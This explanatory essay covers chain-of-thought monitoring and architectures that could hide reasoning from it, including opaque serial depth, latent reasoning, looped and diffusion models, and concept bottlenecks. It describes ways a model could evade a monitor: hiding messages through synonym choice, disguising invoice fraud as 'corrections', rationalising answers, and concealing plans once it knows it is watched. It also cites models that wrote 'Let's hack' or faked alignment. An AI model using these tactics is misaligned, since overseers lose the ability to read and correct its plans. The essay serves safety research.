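Today's reasoning models already do much of their thinking in text. Researchers found that models solved more problems when prompted to think out loud, and developers then trained models to do so at length. Monitoring was not the purpose, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes this readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety that could easily be lost.

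Part of the opportunity comes from how developers score these models. An ordinary chatbot explains its reasoning as part of its answer, and training has pushed its answers towards looking helpful and harmless. Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model usually scores only the final result, so the chain of thought can contain things that training has discouraged in answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their reasoning.

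A chain of thought differs from Jackson's registers in two ways that matter to a monitor. It keeps growing, sometimes to many thousands of words, and no person approves each step. The surrounding software also stores activations from earlier tokens for the network to reuse, so it is unclear how much of the reasoning has to pass through the text.

### How narrow the channel is

With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, the choice of one token conveys at most 17 bits. Inside the network, each layer might hold 4,096 numbers for that token. At 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits per layer, about 3,900 times as many.

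| Channel | Most it can hold |
|---|---|
| One token | 17 bits |
| A thought register of 235 tokens | about 4,000 bits |
| A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens | 17,000 bits |
| One layer's activations for one token | 65,536 bits |

These figures are upper limits. English is predictable, so most tokens convey far fewer than 17 bits, and a network does not use every bit of its activations to store something distinct. Still, the gap is large enough that *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* calls the text channel "hugely limiting". *Neuralese* is a nickname for latent reasoning that carries these long lists of numbers from one step to the next.

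*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* attributes the loss to two steps, when the model converts the final list into probabilities and when it draws a single token. Suppose a delivery robot's model gives "ramp" a probability of 0.55 and "lift" 0.40. The model will probably write "ramp", and the text won't show that "lift" was a close second.

The stored activations let some unwritten work survive, but only for a limited amount of further processing. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each layer can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Suppose layer 30 of a 40-layer model works out an intermediate result while the model is producing a token. When the model produces the next token, only layers 31 to 40 can use that result, and after at most ten more layers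 of processing, the computation reaches the top. To send the result through all 40 layers again, the model has to express it in a token.

Wang and colleagues then removed the restriction. Their network combines each new token with the full list of numbers from the top layer and feeds both into the next pass. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation in a forward pass. In experiments with one-billion-weight models, the new design matched or approached the performance of standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Models with the new design also often wrote shorter reasoning, though the evidence for this is preliminary. A person watching such a model would still see ordinary sentences, but the model would also pass information forward through a second channel thousands of times wider.

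If text is the only channel back to the lower layers, a long computation has to be spread over many tokens, which gives a monitor more to read and more time to intervene. But a person needs about 45 seconds to read the 235 tokens in one of Jackson's full registers, so approving a thousand of them would take more than 12 hours.

Text can hide important information even when the channel is narrow. A ten-digit bank account number takes only about 33 bits. A model could encode any one of about a million messages in a paragraph that reads normally by choosing between pairs of synonyms, such as "big" and "large", at 20 points. Knowing the channel's limit also reveals little about the work done between tokens, since a large network performs billions of calculations before it produces a single word.

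### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might expose a harmful plan. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete the task, which they call *necessity*, or it may write out its reasoning even though it does not need to, which they call *propensity*.

The argument from necessity begins with the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or an AI copying itself to outside computers unnoticed, which seem to require long planning. Planning requires working memory to hold intermediate results for later use. When a series of dependent steps is long enough, a transformer has to store those results in the text. The next section covers the formal version of this claim.

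An agent that pays a company's invoices might try to steal money over three months by inflating 40 invoices and altering the accounts to match. To do this, it would have to keep track of what it had changed and by how much. It probably couldn't work all this out again in one forward pass, so some of it would have to appear in text that the agent reads back. That text could be in the chain of thought, a spreadsheet or a note in a file, so a monitor would need to see all of these.

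The same agent could approve one fraudulent invoice by writing a single word. If it first wrote that the supplier did not exist, the monitor could read this because of the agent's propensity to reason in text, since the task did not require the agent to write it down.

The two grounds fail in different ways. The argument from necessity weakens when a network can do more computation between tokens, either because developers add layers or adopt a design like Wang's. Developers would at least know they had made such a change. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including one called Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the argument still has force for those models, though outsiders have only the company's word for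 the figure.

A model's propensity to reason in writing can disappear without any change to the network's design. The model might learn that someone reads its reasoning, or developers might penalize long chains and lead it to skip important steps. The monitor would then see a clean chain of thought whether or not the model had stopped planning harm. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that when a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety. They add that nobody knows how much the successes of monitoring so far depend on models needing to reason in writing and how much on their propensity to do so. If most of these successes came from propensity, as "Let's hack" may have, they are weak evidence that monitoring would work on a model with a reason to hide its plans.

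Even when a task forces a model to reason in text, the model has to write out only the parts of its reasoning that are too long for one forward pass. The thieving agent might have to write down its list of altered invoices, but it could call them "corrections" and never write that the purpose was theft.

### Why the words keep their ordinary meaning

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, useful information must pass through the tokens, but people may not be able to understand it. For readability, Korbak and colleagues rely on the *natural-language prior*, a model's tendency to use words as people do because it learned them by imitating human writing.

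During pretraining, a model is trained to predict what a person wrote next. After "The lift is broken, so I'll take the", the next word is likely to be "stairs" or "ramp". A model that treated "broken" as meaning "working" would predict badly here and in millions of similar sentences, so training removes such habits. When the model later writes its own reasoning, it starts with the word meanings it learned in pretraining, so writing "the lift is broken" makes it more likely to plan a route by the ramp.

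Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, extend the argument to models trained to write text that looks good to human judges, provided other training pressures are weak. Reasoning training adds another pressure, because it rewards a chain of thought for being useful, whether or not anyone can follow it. The three researchers judge that pretraining still shapes the chain more than reasoning training does, so the chain is probably still quite readable, but that this could change if developers greatly scaled up reasoning training.

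Drawing a token also protects its meaning. Training calculates how slightly changing each number inside a network would affect the score, then makes many such changes. A token interrupts this calculation because there is no slightly different version of the word "ramp". Reinforcement learning can still make whole words more or less likely, but it mostly searches among the kinds of text the model already produces. If developers replaced the token with a list of numbers, training could adjust that list in any direction that helped the next layer, and the result might not correspond to anything in a human language.

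Sheffield and colleagues turn these ideas into a test for whether a text channel counts as readable. The model must have learned from pretraining to produce material in that channel that people understand, which may be code or images as well as prose. Developers must not add new symbols without ordinary meanings, let the model pass on blends of several words, or train it to use familiar words as a code for some other kind of data. A network that translated its activations into English words and decoded them on the next pass would fail the test, even if the words read fluently.

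The test is useful because a company can apply it before training begins. But it depends only on where a channel came from, so a chain of thought still passes even if ordinary reinforcement learning has since made it illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a clear boundary between current models and designs that abandon text, and they recommend measuring the chain's readability separately.

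### Reasoning text as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought does not explain how a model reached its answer. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped them continue the work, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would do many calculations in their head. Someone looking at the board through a window could easily misread it.

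If Sₖ is the text after *k* steps and M(Sₖ) is the token the model generates from it, then Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. The text is a *state*, the information a process needs to continue. This is true even when activations are stored, because a computer could recreate them from the text.

Their main example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program obtains each number by multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products:

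42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but a person who saw only those numbers could not be sure what calculation produced 42. The record might also leave out steps. A program that calculated two numbers at a time and wrote only the second would print 1, 5, 42. Or the symbols might not mean what they seem to. If a program added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 whenever it read one back, its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but an observer who took the numbers literally would be wrong about all of them.

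The examples show that text can support a correct calculation without explaining it, but not that language models use private codes in practice. Levy and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. They hypothesise that pretraining may bias models towards reasoning in line with the ordinary meaning of words, since an elaborate code would conflict with the training text or need extra computation. This is the same idea as the natural-language prior.

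A monitor can also be useful without explaining how the system works. Someone who sees a program print 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and recognises the sequence can predict 42 without knowing how the program multiplies. In the same way, a supervisor who reads "next, delete the backup" can halt an agent without knowing how its network produced that plan. Korbak and colleagues similarly describe the chain of thought as incomplete but still valuable as one layer of protection among several.

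The argument from necessity supports reading plans much better than reading motives. In the whiteboard comparison, the person forgets a half-finished sum at every reset and has to write it down, but keeps the same wishes and has no need to write those down. Likewise, a motive that training has built into a model's weights is available on every forward pass. Models do sometimes reveal motives in their reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite cases where a model that was pretending to share its developers' goals wrote about the pretence. Unless the task required the model to reason about its own goals at length, such evidence depends on the model's propensity to write its reasoning down.

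Levy and colleagues also doubt that one text can fully serve as both the model's working memory and an explanation of its computation. Working memory should contain whatever helps the next step, in the most efficient form, while an explanation should describe the computation in a form people can follow. If the model has to write a clear account, it might leave out information it needs, but readers might not understand what it writes for efficiency.

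### Rationalisation and short plans

A model might also decide first and write its reasons afterwards. On an easy multiple-choice question, it may settle on answer B while reading the question, then write sensible steps that lead to B. The text would misrepresent how the model chose, even if every word had its ordinary meaning.

The usual reply is that a model can rationalise an answer only if it can reach that answer without the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments as evidence that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation when a task is difficult enough. The reply is convincing for the steps that the answer depends on, but a model could still add a false reason for having chosen the task. The same paper proposes separate measures for how legible a chain is and how much of the reasoning it covers, because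 a chain can do well on one and badly on the other.

Short plans are harder to deal with, since the network may not need text to make them. Jackson's main answer is to train the network to take several steps to plan and act. He thinks it would then be very unlikely to do anything competent in a single step. But this training may only give the network a tendency to take small steps, and it could still be able to do more in a single pass. A reliable limit would have to come from the architecture.

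How much this matters depends on what people let the system do. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst harms to require planning, but they note that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. An agent that can only draft payment requests needs a complicated plan to steal a large sum. If the company later lets it release payments of any size, it may be able to steal that sum in one forward pass. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore asks developers who want to rely on readable reasoning to find out which dangerous capabilities their models have without it, and to show that no single forward pass could cause a catastrophe.

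## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can keep out of sight

Developers can work out from a model's design alone how many steps of computation fit between one readable point and the next. This number is called the opaque serial depth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it mathematically in March 2026. Developers can calculate it before they train the model, whereas they can test what the model can do in a single forward pass only after training.

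Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrowed a measure from the theory of computation that depends on what a network computes, regardless of how engineers label its parts. Counting layers would be simpler, but they did not do this because it is unclear what counts as one layer. A transformer layer includes several multiplications by tables of weights, some rescaling, and a step called *attention* that gathers information from earlier tokens. A new architecture may divide the computation differently.

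### Gates, circuits and depth

In this theory, a *circuit* is a set of simple operations, called *gates*, joined by wires that each carry one number and never loop back. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger. It may also change a single number, for example by replacing a negative number with zero. The circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

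Depth measures how long a calculation would take if any number of helpers could work on it at once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but helpers can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the final pair, so the depth is three. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Helpers are less useful when each step needs the result of the previous one.

Planning seems to be a task of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1987 work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on planning when actions have uncertain results. If certain widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits cannot solve this problem in general. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. However, such results describe how the required depth grows with problem size, so they do not establish that a particular network is too shallow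 to plan a particular theft.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Otherwise, one could replace the network with a table of its output for every possible input, and a lookup in that table wouldn't measure how much reasoning the network did.

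The last step is to mark some points in the circuit as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest calculation that leads from marked points to the next marked point. An ordinary model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 forward passes in a row, but if every token counts as readable, its opaque serial depth is only the depth of its deepest pass.

### Working out an upper bound

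Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The algorithm starts at a marked point and works backwards, stopping when it reaches another marked point. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the operations feeding into it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

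| Part of the network | Steps on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1); replace negatives with zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1); add four numbers (2); replace negatives with zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1); add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Because the units in a layer compute in parallel, widening both hidden layers to eight units would raise the number of multiplications from 24 to 80, but the depth only from 9 to 11.

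They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound at full context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens the model is reading. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, so the length of the text accounts for only 120 of the 4,490 steps.

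A hand calculation can take several hours to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that takes a few seconds, though its bounds for these models are about 28 per cent higher because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to argue that *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their weights, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a depth of 4,096, while the program gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is weak because the example had 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and was evaluated on a much shorter text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later ran the program on the Gemma 4 family and found the opposite order, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion.

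### How depth grows in different architectures

Architectures differ far more than models within one family do. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the length of each token's list of numbers, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent steps or revisions. Each formula gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors.

| Architecture | Longest hidden path | Growth |
|---|---|---|
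| Transformer that reasons in text | Once up through the layers | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Up through all the layers, K times | K·L(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Once up through the layers | L(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with unreadable drafts | Up through all the layers, K times | K·L(log T + log D) |
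| Opaque memory | Through any number of earlier sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A *recurrent network* keeps a running list of numbers and updates it at every token, so a hidden calculation can continue from the first word to the last. Opaque memory extends this across sessions. Suppose that each day an agent loads a file of activations it saved the day before, works on them and saves the result. After 100 days, the file could contain the product of 100 sessions of reasoning that was never put into words.

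### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, published a more specific version of the measure called NLS ("natural-language-rooted node-separated") depth. It uses their test for whether a text channel counts as readable. Besides the rules on new symbols, blended words and codes, the test forbids training that sends adjustments backwards through a token as if the token were a continuous quantity.

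The measure applies to whole systems as well as single models. If an agent summarises its work in text when its context window fills up, keeps written notes, or sends other agents messages in English, its NLS depth is still that of one forward pass. Passing on activations instead, in any of these cases, extends the hidden path.

Sheffield and colleagues are stricter than DeepMind about readable text but less strict about gates. One of their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. A single gate can therefore multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative total with zero, which takes three steps in DeepMind's count. This is why their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Depths are comparable only if they are calculated under the same definition.

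For an ordinary transformer, they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here *d* is the length of each token's list, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 40 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 12 and 17. The depth is 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Changing the design gives:

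| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3,280 |
| Text twice as long | 3,320 |
| Lists twice as long | 3,440 |
| All 40 layers run twice per token | 6,560 |
| 1,000 latent steps between readable tokens | 3,280,000 |

Making an ordinary transformer bigger adds little depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights they use per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to rise about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately.

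No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above about 17,000. Developers of closed models don't publish the details needed to calculate theirs, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any of them exceeded twice that depth.

Two Chinese open models are much deeper than their number of layers suggests. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, or about 12,200 in total. The procedure has no learned weights and handles too little information to contain a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues treat this result as a flaw in their measure. Without those steps, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

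Sheffield and colleagues take Kimi-K3 more seriously. It uses a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text, which would normally be updated one token at a time. An equivalent calculation can do much of the updating in parallel, so the depth does not grow in proportion to the text's length the way it would in a fully recurrent network. The depth is still greater than in an ordinary transformer of the same size. They find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the extra depth came from more layers.

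### COCONUT

Developers would have little reason to give up readable reasoning unless the deeper designs worked better. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) found that a method called COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought") had an advantage on at least some problems. Their model writes tokens normally until it enters a latent mode, where it skips choosing a token and feeds the top layer's list of numbers straight back in as the next input. After a fixed number of these *continuous thoughts*, it goes back to writing.

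The researchers started from solutions written out step by step. In the first stage of latent training they replaced the first step with a continuous thought, in the next stage they replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on its predictions of the remaining text, so a continuous thought did not have to preserve the meaning of the step it replaced, as long as it helped with those predictions.

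Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used logic puzzles in which the model must find a chain of statements linking one concept to another while avoiding dead ends. Its accuracy rose as it used more continuous thoughts, and it beat a version trained to write out its reasoning, which often made up links. Continuous thoughts also improved accuracy on school mathematics, but Hao and colleagues do not claim that the method outperformed written reasoning there.

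They think the model did better on the puzzles because it kept several options open. A hospital robot that reasons in text has to write "left" or "right" at a junction and then continue from that word. A continuous thought can represent both routes at once, and the model can drop the worse one a few steps later.

This evidence comes from a very small model. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes applying the same staged training to models with seven to eight billion weights, which needed fewer rounds per stage. Even these models are far smaller than leading systems.

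### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it outputs a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a version that reuses one set of weights for every loop and gives the network a signal marking the current loop. The user can run more loops on a hard problem without adding weights or lengthening the text.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model at a larger scale. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the model had 3.5 billion weights, was trained on 800 billion tokens and could run up to 50 loops, using as much computation at that limit as a model with 50 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks, though they call the model a proof of concept. The loops must run one after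 another, so each adds time, and in standard implementations the memory for stored activations grows with the number of loops.

A looped model may be no deeper than an ordinary one, since two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But many loops can add much more depth. If the 40-layer model in the earlier example ran all its layers 50 times, its depth would be 164,000, nearly ten times the maximum for current open models. The hidden path would still end at the next token. Sheffield and colleagues warn that this would change if all the loops shared one store of activations, because the first loop for a new token could then read what the last loop had computed for an earlier one. A hidden calculation could therefore run through the entire text.

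### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues found a way to feed the top layer's output into the next token's forward pass without the slow training that usually makes such designs impractical. An ordinary transformer trains quickly because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once. If each token needed the finished output for the previous token, the model would have to process them one by one.

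The training program processes the whole text in parallel more than once. After an ordinary first pass, it moves each top-layer list of numbers one position to the right, combines it with the token there and runs the network again. After about three passes, the lists barely change. The first 75 per cent of training can use ordinary single passes, so a developer could start with a conventional, partly trained model and add the hidden channel late in training.

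A model trained on only a few rounds of feedback must handle thousands when it writes a long answer. Models trained on one or two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes on just 3 per cent of the training batches kept the model stable through 1,000 rounds.

The table gives percentage scores for instruction-tuned models with one billion parameters. The full-bandwidth model read each prompt twice before answering.

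| Test | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The models in the first two columns used different amounts of training computation, because the extra passes brought the full-bandwidth model's total to the equivalent of 600 billion tokens. But the full-bandwidth model also beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests, despite using less computation. The gains are modest, and Wang and colleagues did not test larger models, though they expect those to benefit more.

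They also note that latent feedback increases only the opaque depth of writing an answer, not the total depth, because an ordinary transformer already runs all its layers once per token. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, one pass through this 24-layer model has a depth of roughly 1,800. Each token interrupts the hidden path in an ordinary model, but with latent feedback the path continues alongside the words, so a 1,000-token answer has an opaque depth of about 1.8 million.

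The tendency to write shorter reasoning was weaker after instruction training or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a chain of thought harder to monitor, and they suggest developing monitors that read the activations instead.

### DiffusionGemma and the question of what is readable

All these calculations depend on which points count as readable, and there is no precise technical test for that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or considering what form training pushed that information to take. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, showed how much this choice matters.

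One study examined DiffusionGemma, a model based on Gemma 4. It starts with a *canvas* of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. When the canvas is finished, it starts another. Between revisions, it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the lists for the tokens it is considering. If it gives "ramp" a probability of 0.6 and "lift" 0.4, the blend is 0.6 times the list for "ramp" plus 0.4 times the list for "lift".

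The program's upper bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between revisions, 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. It drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's, if people can read what passes between them. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 revisions, though it usually stops after 12 to 16.

To find out which figure was more appropriate, the researchers removed information from the blends by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent and replacing the rest with a uniform spread. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The researchers then examined the surviving tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85 per cent of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the finished text. Therefore, most of the information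 passed between revisions consisted of guesses about the answer.

The result is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a rich private language for these tasks. However, the lower depth strictly applies only to a model that runs with the filter on, and even then a monitor would have to read the drafts as well as the final text. In one experiment, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. It often wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it, so a digit necessary to the calculation was missing from the final text.

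The drafts can also be hard to follow. In one example, the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told to answer before explaining. It first favoured 9, then filled in its explanation further down the canvas and went back to change the answer to 8. Someone reading the finished text would think the answer came first. Even so, DiffusionGemma's final text was about as useful to monitors as Gemma 4's, perhaps because long answers fill several canvases and the model can carry reasoning from one canvas to the next only through finished text.

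Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth despite these findings. Their rules exclude blends of tokens because the model did not learn to read blends from human writing. They also expect methods for interpreting hidden states to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues agree that their result may not carry over to other designs, since DiffusionGemma is built to keep its blends close to ordinary tokens, and heavy reinforcement learning might change what the blends mean. DeepMind's experiment is more informative than a rule like Redwood's but requires a finished model, so a developer choosing an architecture before training would have to use the rule.

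### What models can do without writing

A low NLS depth limits how many hidden steps a model can take in a row, but not how much it can do in those steps. For example, developers can train a model to do in one forward pass what it previously wrote out in several steps. Its NLS depth stays the same, but a monitor can read less of its reasoning. The same happens when training makes the written chain illegible.

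The more direct approach is to test models while forbidding them to reason in writing. *Think Fast* (Gould and colleagues, June 2026) does this to estimate how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought. Researchers usually define a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. Engels and colleagues cite the study as evidence that recent models can handle longer tasks without written reasoning. They also cite findings that these models increasingly combine several facts in one forward pass, and that they do better at mathematics when given meaningless filler tokens. Filler adds no readable reasoning, but it gives the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel.

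Such tests measure ability more directly than depth does, but they are hard to interpret. A model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, deliberately or not. Researchers can train it to perform as well as possible without writing out its reasoning, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that heavy training of this sort might teach it new abilities. The results also arrive too late to influence the choice of architecture.

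Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A thousand agents that share activations could do far more hidden computation than one agent, even if their combined depth were no greater. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the total computation that AI systems can do together without communicating through readable text.

Depth also does not indicate a model's motives, because a motive stored in the weights does not require a long calculation. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth even if training has given one harmless motives and the other dangerous ones.

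### Astra's reported architecture

These distinctions matter for interpreting OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reports suggested that Astra might be a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to concerns about the architecture by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

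The statement doesn't settle whether the model loops its layers, since a model with fewer layers could run them twice and stay within the stated depth. If Pachocki counted all the computation between readable tokens, the statement rules out 1,000 latent steps between them. If he counted only a single forward pass, a model could also have a hidden channel from each token to the next, as in the full-bandwidth transformer, and stay within that depth. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture either, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a number.

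Even on the more reassuring reading, Astra could be two or three times deeper than OpenAI's best earlier models if, as Sheffield and colleagues think is plausible, those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues project for ordinary transformers, a threefold increase would take more than five years. They say greater depth may be why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, but that the cause remains unclear. They want developers to report depth calculated under a published definition, which would show whether the architecture could account for the difference.

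## Training networks whose internal parts have readable meanings

A network's depth limits how long a hidden calculation can run between two readable points, but even a short one can be impossible to follow. Some researchers therefore constrain the network during training so that the numbers inside it correspond to things people can name.

### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced one such design, the *concept bottleneck model*, in 2020. Its first stage turns an input x into a short list of numbers c, one for each named concept. Its second stage computes the decision y from those numbers alone:

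x → c → y

One of Koh's networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and another identified birds from attributes such as wing colour. Both were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The method needs training images labelled with both the concepts and the right answers.

Suppose a company uses this design to decide which invoices to hold for review. The first stage reads an invoice and gives each of three concepts a value between 0 and 1. The second stage multiplies each value by a fixed weight, subtracts 2.5 from the total and holds the invoice if the result is above zero.

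| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Unusual amount | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Resembles an earlier invoice | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fixed deduction | | | −2.5 |
| Score | | | 1.4 |

The network holds the invoice, mainly because the supplier looks new. If a clerk knows the company has used this supplier for years, she can set the first value to 0. The score then falls to −1.3, and the network pays the invoice. An ordinary network has no single number she could correct this way.

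However, the values can carry information that their names do not mention, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Suppose fraudulent invoices tend to arrive at weekends, but nobody made the day a concept. If engineers train both stages together, they reward the first stage for anything that improves the final decision. It might learn to give new suppliers 0.8 on weekdays and 0.9 at weekends. With the other two concepts at zero, the scores would be:

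Weekday: 3 × 0.8 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the network pays
Weekend: 3 × 0.9 − 2.5 = 0.2, so the network holds the invoice

An auditor would read both values as "probably a new supplier" and would not learn that the day had decided the case.

Engineers could round every value to 0 or 1, which would give the second stage the same input for these two invoices. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, and the first stage could still push a borderline supplier's value over the rounding threshold only at weekends. A stronger remedy is to train the first stage on the concept labels alone, so that errors in the final decision are never used to adjust it.

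Without leakage, the network can use only the concepts its designers thought to name. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Some designers therefore add a side channel of unlabelled numbers, which recovers accuracy but lets the network base its decisions on information that nobody can read.

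### A concept layer in a language model

Concept bottlenecks were first developed for images and tables, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun building language models around them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs built a large example, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights.

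The first obstacle was compiling the list of concepts, since a language model needs far more than three. Guide Labs used software to extract hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merge them into over 33,000 concepts, and label more than a trillion tokens of training text. Each label applies to a whole passage, so training requires a concept to be active somewhere in the passage but does not specify where.

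The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores each possible token. It splits the top layer's list of numbers, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the lists for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model formed by itself, and ε is the remainder. The scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from k, u and ε.

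The three parts always add up to the original list, so the module does not block any information. Training randomly drops some of ε to discourage the model from relying on it, but information can still reach the output without passing through a labelled concept. Steerling therefore does not have an interpretable bottleneck in the strict sense.

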